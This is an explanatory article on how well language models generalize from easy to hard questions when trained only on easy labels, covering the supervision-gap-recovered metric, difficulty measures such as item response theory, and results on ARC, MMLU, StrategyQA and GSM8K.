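# Easy-to-hard generalization of language models on question answering and exam benchmarks

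## The question and how an experiment answers it

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a language model performs on hard test questions after supervision with easy questions only. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, a stage called pretraining. Supervision is any use of labelled examples, which are questions paired with their correct answers. Most of the research on question answering uses school and university science exams, trivia, and problems that take several steps of reasoning. A program can check the answers, and many of the questions come with an indication of difficulty, such as a grade level.

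Easy-to-hard generalization matters in practice because hard labels tend to be more expensive and less reliable than easy ones. Almost any adult can label a third-grade science question, but a question from a specialist field needs a specialist, who charges more and may still be wrong. *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data* (Hase, 2024) suggests, without measuring it, that some kinds of hard data can easily cost twice as much to collect as easy data from the same field and contain twice as much error. If easy labels work nearly as well as hard ones, developers can save that money. In fields where nobody can label the hard questions reliably, easy labels may be the only ones available. This is part of a wider problem that AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to give a model a correct training signal on work that people cannot readily judge.

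*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of the expense. The test has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. It had a prize pool of $500,000 and nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The leading models of the time failed about 13,000 of the submitted questions, which then went through two rounds of human review. One published sample concerns the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail, and few people could confirm the answer.

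Many of the exam's answers are still in doubt. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of them, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a research organisation, compared the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the whole exam and found that 668 questions needed no changes, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain. These counts are not an error rate for the answers, because the flaws also include missing assumptions, bad notation and faulty explanations. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined the 98 questions, out of 202, on which the grader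 had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 86 of these failures to the reference answer or the question itself, and only eight to the model.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for hard questions in general. The exam's makers accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a question with a wrong reference answer passes that filter easily because a correct response is marked as a failure. Auditing only the questions that a strong model always "misses" raises the share of bad ones further. Still, anyone who wants hard questions for training has to find the same scarce experts, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites error rates of up to 40% among PhD holders and PhD students on sufficiently specialised physics problems.

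### Three conditions, one set of hard questions

An experimenter cannot score a model on questions whose answers nobody knows. Experimenters therefore usually take hard questions that do have trustworthy answers and, as Hase put it in conversation with Filan in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, pretend that nobody can label them. They then test the same model on the same hard questions under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model gets no labelled examples, and its accuracy serves as the baseline. In the easy-supervised condition, it gets labelled easy questions. In the hard-supervised condition, it gets labelled hard questions that are not in the test, and its accuracy represents what a developer could have achieved by paying for hard labels.

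The comparison is fair only if the easy and hard training sets are the same size. Hard questions used for training can't also be used for testing, so a shortage of hard questions limits the size of both training sets. One of Hase and colleagues' datasets had only 603 college-level questions, so they limited every training set to 160 examples, easy or hard. They also ran each experiment five times with different random draws of training questions, because the choice of examples can change the result.

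The zero-shot condition matters as much as the other two. Suppose that a model scores 57% after easy supervision and 58% after hard supervision. That looks like a triumph for the easy labels until one learns that the model would have scored 57% with no labels at all. Hase and colleagues therefore measure how much of the benefit of hard supervision the easy supervision delivers, and call the result the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

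SGR = (easy-supervised accuracy − zero-shot accuracy) / (hard-supervised accuracy − zero-shot accuracy)

All three accuracies come from the hard test questions. In an invented example, a model gets 50% of them right zero-shot, 57% after easy supervision and 58% after hard supervision. Easy supervision raises accuracy by seven percentage points and hard supervision by eight, so SGR is 7/8, or 87.5%.

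An SGR of 100% means that easy labels helped as much as hard ones, and a value above 100% means that they helped more. At 0%, the model did no better with easy labels than with none. As long as hard supervision helps at all, a negative value means that easy supervision made the model worse. If the model in the example had fallen to 48% after easy supervision, its SGR would be −2/8, or −25%. This can happen with real models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training on questions of a very different difficulty from the test questions sometimes pushed accuracy below the zero-shot baseline.

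SGR measures how much of the benefit of hard supervision easy supervision recovers, not how skilled the model is. The invented model with an SGR of 87.5% still gets 43% of the hard questions wrong. The ratio is also unstable when hard supervision adds little, because its denominator is then small. The values Hase and colleagues report are usually between 70% and 100%.

A group at OpenAI used a different baseline, the weaker model's accuracy, when studying the related problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Hase told Filan that he and his colleagues preferred the zero-shot baseline because pretrained models sometimes beat laypeople without any examples. In those cases, a baseline set at the layperson's accuracy would count what the model could already do as a gain from the easy labels.

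### How the labels reach the model

Experimenters supply labels in three main ways, which differ in how much of the model they change.

In-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged. The experimenter writes a prompt with a few example questions and their answers, followed by the test question. Hase and colleagues used ten examples for some datasets and eight for others, having seen little gain from more. For multiple-choice questions, they computed the probability that the model assigns to each answer option as the continuation of the prompt and took the most probable option as its answer. Zero-shot scoring generally works the same way, but without the examples.

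A linear probe also leaves the model unchanged but trains a small classifier on its internal activations, the long lists of numbers a network produces as it processes text. For each answer option, Hase and colleagues gave the model the question together with that option and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) from the middle and final layers. These activations form a single list of numbers, z. The probe scores the option by the weighted sum w·z, where w contains one weight for each number in z, and it answers with the highest-scoring option. Training adjusts w so that the correct option tends to outscore the others across the labelled examples. For the largest model in the study, z has 16,384 entries and there are only 160 training examples, so a penalty on large weights is needed to keep the fit stable. The probe is too simple to do any reasoning of its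 own, so if it picks out correct answers to hard questions, the information that separates right from wrong was already present in the activations.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, so that it gives the labelled answers more readily. Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. QLoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less. It compresses the original weights and freezes them, then adds to selected weight matrices a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, and trains only those two. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 (the setting Hase and colleagues chose) has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 67 million. With 160 examples, their training typically took about twelve updates, which is few by the standards of the field.

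Models do better on some problems if they write out their reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. In one hard problem that Hase and colleagues reproduce, a man hires a driver to take him 30 miles to work and 30 miles back, five days a week for 50 weeks. He pays $2 a mile plus a bonus of $150 a month, and the task is to find his total for the year. A model using chain of thought would write that 60 miles cost $120 a day, 250 working days cost $30,000, and the bonuses come to $1,800, for a total of $31,800. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, solved this problem after a prompt whose examples took only two or three steps each.

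Writing out the reasoning steps can improve accuracy substantially. On one trivia dataset, the same model, fine-tuned with QLoRA on questions of mixed difficulty, scored 66.4% when it answered directly and 75.1% with chain of thought. But with chain of thought, each training example also includes a full worked solution, which the model learns to imitate. On multi-step problems, a model trained on easy examples imitates short solutions, while one trained on hard examples imitates long ones. Any difference between the two models may therefore come partly from the length of the solutions rather than from their being harder in other ways.

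### The questions themselves

A handful of public datasets recur across the studies.

| Dataset | Questions | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | US school science, grades 3 to 8 | Multiple choice, usually four options |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many school, university and professional subjects | Four options |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder successor to MMLU that leans more on reasoning | Up to ten options |
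| StrategyQA | General-knowledge trivia that requires combining several facts | Yes or no |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems, like the one about the driver | A number |
| BIG-Bench Hard | A selection of varied tasks on which earlier language models did not beat the average human rater | Mixed |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about long invented stories, such as murder mysteries | Multiple choice |

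Researchers often use only part of a dataset. Hase and colleagues, for example, took high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, and counted the high-school questions as easy and the college questions as hard. School level is one of several ways to rank questions by difficulty, and these often produce different rankings.

Two computer science questions illustrate the gap between the two levels. An easy question, invented for illustration, is "A program sets x to 3 and then sets y to x plus 2. What is the value of y?" A hard question, paraphrased from the college part of MMLU, describes a program with six assignments, several of which use values that other assignments produce. Each assignment takes one unit of time, and as many processors as needed can run at once. The task is to find the smallest number of time units in which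 the program can finish. Both questions require knowing what an assignment does, but the hard one also requires working out which assignments have to wait for which others, which the easy question doesn't teach.

### What earlier work led researchers to expect

Evidence from smaller networks suggested that training on easy examples alone would not be enough to solve hard problems. Curriculum learning uses easy examples to prepare a network for hard ones, but it still trains on the hard ones later. Research on compositional generalization provided more direct evidence. It tests whether a network can combine familiar parts in a new way, for instance carry out "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice", and networks often failed. Hase pointed out to Filan that the training data in such tests deliberately lacks what the test problem requires, whereas a large language model's pretraining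 data probably includes a good deal of college science. He and his colleagues suggest this as the likely reason their results were so different, though they call it speculation. They also see no contradiction with the older failures, because SGR compares a model with its own zero-shot and hard-supervised scores. A model can get most long problems wrong and still recover most of the gap between those two scores, if training on hard examples would not have helped it much either.

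## How questions are sorted into easy and hard

Hase and colleagues list several things that can make a question hard for people. It may require special training, take a long time, or leave people unsure of their answer. People with similar expertise may disagree about it even though a correct answer exists. Sometimes the only reliable way to find the answer is slow or noisy, such as running an experiment. Few public datasets record how long people took to label a question or how often they got it wrong, so researchers sort questions by the information the datasets do contain, or by how often language models fail on them.

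### Measures based on people

Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty, including grade level, expert rating and Bloom's taxonomy. Grade level is the stage of schooling at which a student could usually answer the question. An expert rating is a specialist's overall judgement, from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard). Bloom's taxonomy, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published in 1956, ranks the kind of thinking a question requires. In the version used here, levels 1 to 5 are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating. A question asking for the boiling point of water is level 1, and one asking which of two experiments better tests a hypothesis is level 5.

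The number of reasoning steps comes from human-written solutions. On GSM8K it is the number of steps in the worked solution, and on StrategyQA it is the number of facts to combine. The last two measures are question length in words and answer length in characters. Longer questions can involve more premises, and longer answers may reflect more specific or complex problems.

The cut-offs between easy, medium and hard were as follows.

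| Dataset | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade level | 3–5 | 6–7 | 8 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ARC | Bloom level | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| MMLU (five science subjects) | School level | High school | None | College |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 3 | 4–5 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–11 |
| Any | Question or answer length | Shortest 30% | Middle 40% | Longest 30% |

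The gap between easy and hard is wider on some benchmarks than on others. On GSM8K, every hard problem takes at least three more steps than any easy one. MMLU has no medium group, so a high-school question can be labeled easy and a college question of about the same difficulty labeled hard. Answer length is a meaningless measure of difficulty on StrategyQA, because sorting its yes-or-no questions that way would only separate the noes from the yeses.

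To check the measures, Hase and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B at each level of difficulty. Its accuracy fell as the questions got harder on every measure except answer length on MMLU. But the measures correlated fairly weakly with each other, so two studies of ARC, one sorting by grade level and the other by question length, could have quite different sets of hard questions.

### A measure based on loss

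The seventh measure in the study rates difficulty from models' predictions, without human judgement. Hase and colleagues took four models with roughly 7 billion weights each: Falcon, Mistral, Persimmon and the first version of Llama. They trained each one separately on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 labelled questions. After each run, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer of a question outside the training set. They averaged these probabilities over the five training sizes and then over the four models, and a low average means the question is hard.

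In an invented example, the probability of the correct answer to one question rises from 0.30 after 5 training examples to 0.45, 0.65, 0.80 and then 0.90 after 900. The average is 0.62. For another question, the probabilities are 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.33 and 0.45, which average 0.30. The second question is harder by this measure because the models' probability for the correct answer rises more slowly with added training examples and reaches only 0.45.

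The measure is called minimum description length, a term from information theory. With an efficient code, a label that a model gives probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to record. A label with a probability of one half takes one bit and a label with a probability of one quarter takes two, so less probable labels have longer descriptions. The number of bits is also a form of loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Training-dynamics measures are related, but they track a label's probability over a single training run.

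Hase and colleagues deliberately used small models to stand in for people who cannot label the hard questions. The 70-billion-weight model stands in for the more capable system that someone wants to train. The procedure uses up 1,000 questions per dataset for training and validation, so they ran it in full only on ARC and GSM8K. Elsewhere they used the probabilities that the small models gave without this training. The small models must also be reasonably good at the task, and they did so badly on GSM8K that Hase and colleagues left this measure out of their comparison of measures.

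### Item response theory

Kordi and colleagues used item response theory (IRT), a statistical method common in educational testing. From a table of right and wrong answers, it estimates the difficulty of the questions together with the ability of the test-takers, which here are language models.

The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, and only the difference between them matters:

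P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. A stronger model, with an ability of 2, has a 50% chance at difficulty 2.

The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models with results for each question. Each dataset had answers from between 4,354 models (BIG-Bench Hard) and 5,870 models (GSM8K). For MMLU-Pro, the table had 4,359 models and 12,032 questions, or about 52 million entries. Kordi and colleagues estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from these entries using an approximate Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each number, and took the average of each range. They then ranked each dataset's questions by difficulty and split them into ten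 equal bins, from bin 0 (easiest) to bin 9 (hardest), so that they could train on one bin and test on the rest.

They also tried richer versions of IRT. The fullest one they considered adds three numbers for each question:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model gets the question right by guessing. The ceiling, d, allows for questions that even the best models sometimes miss. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The Rasch model sets c to 0 and both d and a to 1.

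Some of these additions are realistic. Blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds a quarter of the time, but under the Rasch model a sufficiently weak language model would almost never succeed. With a floor of 0.25 on the chance of success, the language model of ability 1 would have a 45% chance of answering the question of difficulty 2 correctly, instead of 27%.

The extra numbers allow more than one fit to the same failures. If no model answers a question correctly, the fit can give it a very high difficulty or a ceiling near zero. With a ceiling near zero, the difficulty can take almost any value without changing the predictions. When Kordi and colleagues used the four-number version, questions that no model had answered correctly ended up in the middle bins instead of the hardest one. Adding a guessing floor caused a similar problem, because the fit treated some easy questions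 as guessable and gave them high difficulties. Kordi and colleagues therefore kept the Rasch model, which also had lower error.

If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in essentially the same order as the share of models that got them right. Estimating the models' ability separately from question difficulty matters more when different models have answered different questions. The difficulty scores are best read as rescaled failure rates across the leaderboard.

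Kordi and colleagues refitted the ranking with random subsets containing 25%, 50% and 75% of the models, and the results correlated with the full ranking at between 0.998 and 1.000. High correlations would be expected, since even a quarter of the leaderboard is more than 1,000 models, and a random quarter resembles the whole. A better test used two models from the later Qwen3 family, which were not included in the fitting. Their zero-shot accuracy also fell as the bins got harder, although Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that a question's difficulty could change as models improve.

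Wrong reference answers can make questions look harder than they are, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Kordi and colleagues read samples from the hardest bins and found no sign of systematic mislabelling. On GSM8K, they found five wrong labels in the hardest bin, less than 4% of that bin's questions.

### How far the measures agree

Kordi and colleagues compared IRT difficulty with the human measures using Spearman correlations, which depend only on the order of the questions. A value of 1 means two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. The table shows selected results, including some for MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems.

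| Human measure | Dataset | Correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were weak. On ARC, grade level, expert rating and Bloom level had slightly positive correlations with IRT difficulty, and on MMLU-Pro the distinction between high school and college had almost none. The 0.56 for answer length on MATH, reported in the paper's main text, needs some caution because a caption in the appendix describes answer length as consistently negatively correlated with IRT difficulty and lists only the GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard results as moderately positive.

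The difference between GSM8K and MATH may be partly statistical. The leaderboard uses only MATH problems from the highest of the dataset's five difficulty levels. Their difficulty therefore varies less than in the full dataset, which can weaken its correlation with the number of steps. The GSM8K problems aren't filtered by difficulty, and they range from two steps to more than six.

Grade levels and step counts describe a question but don't record how people did on it. Studies that use human ratings or exam results find more agreement between people and models in some subjects than in others. *RIDE* (2025) compared models' average accuracy on mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and found a correlation of −0.52, meaning that accuracy tended to fall as difficulty rose. Item response theory (IRT) difficulty, fitted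 to the answers of 35 models, tracked the human ratings about as well as the models' plain error rate did.

On medical exams the relationship was weaker. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) compared the probability that a single model gave to the correct option with the question's difficulty for real candidates. The best correlation was 0.39 on the certification exam for American physician assistants and about 0.3 on the licensing exam for doctors. Whether the model answered correctly was less informative. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) made a similar comparison on a national test of American schoolchildren and found low correlations, few of them statistically significant. One model's answers are noisier than an average over thousands of models, so these results probably understate the agreement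 somewhat. Even so, a question's difficulty for people is a poor substitute for its difficulty for models.

Kordi and colleagues give examples of questions whose grade level doesn't match their IRT difficulty. In a third-grade question from ARC, a ball is rolling along the ground and a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The options are that it stops, slows down, speeds up in the same direction, or carries on unchanged. The correct answer is that it speeds up. This question is in the hardest IRT bin, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm that dams do to rivers is in the easiest bin.

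MMLU-Pro has similar examples. A high-school statistics question in the hardest bin asks for the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The calculation gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. A college question in the easiest bin asks what type of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. The answer is a transferase. The chemistry is more advanced than the statistics, but the name "transferase" makes the answer easy to guess. Such details can greatly affect a model's score and are unrelated to school level.

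### Difficulty scores from human and model attempts

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches. It assembled six datasets and gave every problem a difficulty score between 0 and 1, with an estimate of the score's uncertainty. For three of the datasets, the scores come from human attempts at mathematics competitions, programming contests and chess puzzles. For the other three, GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande, they come from language models' answers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Winogrande is a test of common sense in which the model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

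The competition organisers publish the percentage of students who solved each mathematics problem, and Ding and colleagues fitted an IRT model with a guessing floor to these percentages. Kordi and colleagues later rejected adding such a floor. One easy problem, with a difficulty score of 0.13, is to find how many cupcakes two people can frost together in five minutes. A hard one, with a score of 0.78, is to find the largest possible number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table where no row or column contains more than four distinct integers.

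Programmers and chess players improve with practice, so a single fixed ability score for each person would not fit them well. For these datasets, Ding and colleagues used Glicko-2, a rating system that treats each attempt at a problem as a game between the person and the problem. If the person solves it, their rating rises and the problem's rating falls. If they fail, the reverse happens. The size of the change depends on how surprising the result was and how uncertain the ratings were beforehand. A problem's final rating is its difficulty. The chess website Lichess already rates its puzzles this way, so Ding and colleagues rescaled its existing ratings.

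For the datasets scored from models' answers, they searched for a subset of the leaderboard's models whose average accuracy ranked the questions as closely as possible to the way people did. They also asked 50 students which question in a pair would be harder for an average high-school graduate. Five students judged each pair, and the majority decided. The IRT scores agreed with the majority on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the Winogrande pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

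These percentages are not independent evidence that models and people find the same questions hard, because Ding and colleagues chose the models for their agreement with human judgements. They also selected pairs on which the leaderboard's models had clearly different accuracies, then dropped pairs whose difficulty scores were too close to separate given their uncertainty, which made the remaining pairs easier to put in order. The students gave only their impressions of difficulty, since the survey told them they didn't need to solve the questions. Some said the ARC and Winogrande pairs were hard to compare, but they didn't say this about GSM8K, where the amount of arithmetic is easy to see.

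### Labelling cost and model failure

Of these measures, grade level and expert ratings reflect the cost of human labelling best, because they suggest who could answer correctly. They are still only a rough guide, since most students may be unable to solve a competition problem even though its author has already written down the answer. IRT difficulty from the leaderboard and minimum description length both estimate how likely a model is to fail, but Hase and colleagues used minimum description length with small models to imitate a supervisor weaker than the system being trained. Question and answer length are poor guides to cost or failure, while the number of reasoning steps is more useful on GSM8K than on MATH.

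The question about the rolling ball is hard for models but cheap to label, so a developer who wants better answers to such questions can label more of them. Labeling the enzyme question takes someone who knows some biochemistry, but most models already answer it correctly. Easy-to-hard generalization is most valuable for questions that are expensive to label and that the model is likely to get wrong, and finding them requires measuring both labeling cost and difficulty for the model.

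## Easy against hard supervision on four question-answering datasets

The claim that easy labels deliver 70–100% of the benefit of hard ones comes from Hase and colleagues, who compared easy and hard training questions from ARC, five MMLU science subjects, StrategyQA and GSM8K. Most of their results are for the base version of Llama 2 70B, which Meta had pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They repeated parts of the work with smaller Llama 2 models, the chat version of the 70B model, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B and Alibaba's Qwen-72B. All of these models date from 2023 and are now several generations old. With no examples, Llama 2 70B answered 48.3% of the college science questions correctly, which is well above the 25% expected from guessing but leaves plenty of room to improve.

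### Design and statistics

Prompts contained 10 examples for ARC and MMLU, and 8 examples with worked reasoning for StrategyQA and GSM8K. Linear probes and QLoRA used 160 training questions. In each of the five runs, Hase and colleagues tested the model on the questions they hadn't drawn for training.

They fixed the length of training in advance. Stopping when accuracy on hard labelled questions peaked would have let hard labels influence the supposedly easy-only condition. They did use hard test accuracy to choose one setting, the maximum length of a written-out solution, so that the model would have room to finish its reasoning on hard problems.

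The computer science question about six assignments, described earlier, shows how easy supervision can change a model's answer. The options are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of time, and the correct answer is 3. Zero-shot, Llama 2 70B gave the highest probability, 32.3%, to the answer 1, and 22.2% to the correct answer. After a prompt with four high-school computer science questions, the probability of the correct answer rose to 27.1%, just ahead of the answer 2 at 26.7%. This adds as much to accuracy as a confident correct answer would, although the probabilities are still close to an even split.

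To estimate the uncertainty in SGR, Hase and colleagues used a block bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling its results. Each condition gives a table with one row per test question and one column per run, and each cell records whether the model was right. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw rows at random, with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all. Use the same rows for all three conditions.
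2. Draw columns in the same way, but separately for each condition, because the runs in one condition have no connection with those in another.
3. Compute the three accuracies and the SGR from the resampled tables.

They repeated this 100,000 times and took a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the results. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of both test questions and training examples, although five runs are a small sample of the possible prompts.

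### Results for in-context learning

The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B with in-context learning. The last column uses the same formula for accuracy on all the test questions, including the easy and medium ones.

| Dataset and measure | Hard test questions | SGR | Same ratio on all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1,588 | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
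| ARC, Bloom level | 1,588 | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU, high school or college | 603 | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

The paper lists a count of 1,588 for all three ARC measures, which is probably wrong for at least one of them. The measures pick out different questions, and the much wider interval for expert rating suggests a smaller group of questions.

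The estimates are all above 70%, but most of the intervals are very wide. On StrategyQA the interval runs from −21% to 165%, so the data are consistent with easy examples doing slight harm or clearly outperforming hard ones. The paper describes the results as statistically significant, which is true of five of the six (each with p < 0.02). The p-value for StrategyQA is 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

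These p-values test whether SGR differs from zero, meaning whether easy supervision helps at all. That is a weaker claim than the headline that easy labels deliver at least 70% of the benefit, which would require the whole interval to lie above 70%. Only the intervals for ARC by grade level and ARC by Bloom level do. The interval for MMLU starts at 38% and the one for GSM8K at 19%.

The intervals are wide because the gains are small and there are few hard questions. On MMLU, accuracy on college questions rose from 48.3% zero-shot to 53.5% with high-school examples and 53.6% with college examples. The last two differ by less than one question out of 603, but hard supervision added only 5.3 points, or about 32 questions, so a few changed answers can move SGR a lot. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 66.2% with easy examples and 68.3% with hard ones, a difference of 2.1 points, or nine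 questions, between easy and hard. The result is most certain on ARC by grade level, where Hase and colleagues' slides on the study list accuracies of 83.1% zero-shot, 89.7% with easy examples and 89.9% with hard ones.

The all-question figures have narrower intervals because they use between 1,746 and 3,521 questions, but they include easy questions, and good results on those don't help a developer who trains on easy labels in order to do well on hard questions. The average can therefore mislead, as it does on GSM8K. On hard problems, Llama 2 70B scored 23.7% after easy examples and 28.2% after hard ones. On easy problems, it scored 68.3% after easy examples and 62.3% after hard ones. Across all problems, it scored between 45% and 46% with either kind of example. Hase and colleagues point to this near-equality when they discuss the weaker result on GSM8K, but it comes from a gain on easy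 problems cancelling a loss on hard ones.

The SGR for GSM8K also depends heavily on an unusually low baseline. Llama 2 70B solved only 4.8% of the GSM8K problems zero-shot, compared with about 56% after eight examples of mixed difficulty. The zero-shot prompt contained a solution template with blanks such as "[step one]", followed by an instruction to try the real problem. A base model may well fail to follow such a prompt even when it can do the arithmetic. If so, any worked examples, including easy ones, would bring a large gain by showing the model what to do.

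SGR falls as the zero-shot baseline rises, even if both supervised scores stay the same. With accuracies of 23.7% after easy supervision and 28.2% after hard supervision, an SGR of 79% or 80% implies that the model solved about 6% of the hard problems zero-shot. If a better prompt had raised only the zero-shot score, to 15%, SGR would be 8.7/13.2, or 66%. At a baseline of 20%, it would be 45%. In all three cases, the model solves about 16% fewer hard problems with easy supervision than with hard supervision.

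Two other models gave similar results on StrategyQA. With four examples in the prompt instead of eight, the SGR was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 79% for Mixtral. Qwen-72B's accuracy rose from about 56% to 85% with either easy or hard examples, but Hase and colleagues suspect that its training data included StrategyQA. The results also held on MMLU for Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

### Other measures of difficulty

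The six comparisons above use grade level, expert rating, Bloom level and reasoning steps. Hase and colleagues also sorted the questions by length and by minimum description length, which is based on how much probability smaller models give the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the hard questions by each of these measures, again for Llama 2 70B with in-context learning. The SGR values are calculated from the three accuracies.

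| Dataset | Measure | Zero-shot | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Question length | 82.7% | 87.3% | 89.6% | 67% |
| ARC | Answer length | 85.4% | 89.9% | 91.7% | 71% |
| ARC | Description length, small models untrained | 71.9% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 81% |
| ARC | Description length, small models with linear probes | 68.9% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 79% |
| ARC | Description length, small models with QLoRA | 65.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 84% |
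| MMLU | Question length | 45.1% | 49.3% | 51.2% | 69% |
| MMLU | Answer length | 59.7% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 72% |
| MMLU | Description length, small models untrained | 37.4% | 48.1% | 46.6% | 116% |
| StrategyQA | Question length | 60.7% | 64.2% | 68.8% | 43% |
| StrategyQA | Description length, small models untrained | 26.9% | 66.6% | 83.6% | 70% |

Hase and colleagues describe these values as high, and most of them are, but they are generally lower than the values for school level and expert judgement. On ARC, SGR was nearly 100% when people's judgements defined difficulty, but about 80% when the failures of small models did. When question length defined difficulty, SGR was just below 70% on ARC and MMLU and 43% on StrategyQA.

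The low figures for question length don't necessarily mean that easy supervision fails on harder questions, because length is a poor guide to difficulty (see the previous section). Some of the advantage of "hard" examples here may come from long questions in the prompt resembling long test questions in ways unrelated to difficulty.

The last row of the table needs a different explanation. Hard examples raised accuracy from 26.9% to 83.6%, well above the roughly 73% the same model reached on StrategyQA as a whole. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, "yes" and "no". If the small models answer "no" too often, for instance, then most of the questions they get wrong will have the answer "yes", and so will most of the hard examples in the prompt. Those examples could raise accuracy merely by making the large model answer "yes" more often. The paper doesn't test this, but it would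 explain why the model scored higher on the hard questions than on the full dataset.

### Comparison of training methods

In-context learning generally gave the best results for easy supervision. The next table compares the SGR of all three methods for Llama 2 70B on the same six hard test sets. The in-context learning values differ by up to a percentage point from the earlier ones, which come from the bootstrap.

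| Dataset and measure | In-context learning | Linear probe | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, grade level | 97% | 110% | 114% |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | 121% | 108% |
| ARC, Bloom level | 100% | 98% | 114% |
| MMLU, high school or college | 98% | 69% | 74% |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 72% | 61% | 69% |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 80% | Not possible | 50% |

On ARC, all three methods recovered essentially the whole gap. The values above 100% probably reflect noise in a small gain rather than an advantage for easy labels. With training questions of mixed difficulty, probes and QLoRA each improved accuracy by about 3.5 points over zero-shot, and in-context learning improved it by almost six. When the gain is 3.5 points, a difference of a third of a point between easy and hard labels changes SGR by about ten percentage points.

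On MMLU, probes and QLoRA recovered about 70% of the gap, while in-context learning recovered nearly all of it. Probes and QLoRA were also less effective on MMLU in general. With mixed training questions, a probe reached 53.0% accuracy and QLoRA 52.8%, each trained on 160 examples, while in-context learning reached 56.8% with ten. The lower SGR for probes and QLoRA is therefore a share of a smaller benefit.

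On StrategyQA, the probe was at a disadvantage because, unlike the other two methods, it couldn't use chain of thought. This disadvantage has little to do with the difficulty of its training questions. The probe couldn't work on GSM8K because the dataset has no answer options to score.

QLoRA on GSM8K is the clearest exception to the 70–100% range. It recovered only half of the gap, while in-context learning recovered about 80% with the same kind of easy problem. Fine-tuning a model on the short solutions of easy problems may make it more likely to stop early than showing it those solutions in a prompt. This explanation fits the numbers, but Hase and colleagues didn't test it. They published confidence intervals only for in-context learning, and with 333 hard problems, the true difference between the methods could be much smaller or larger than 30 percentage points.

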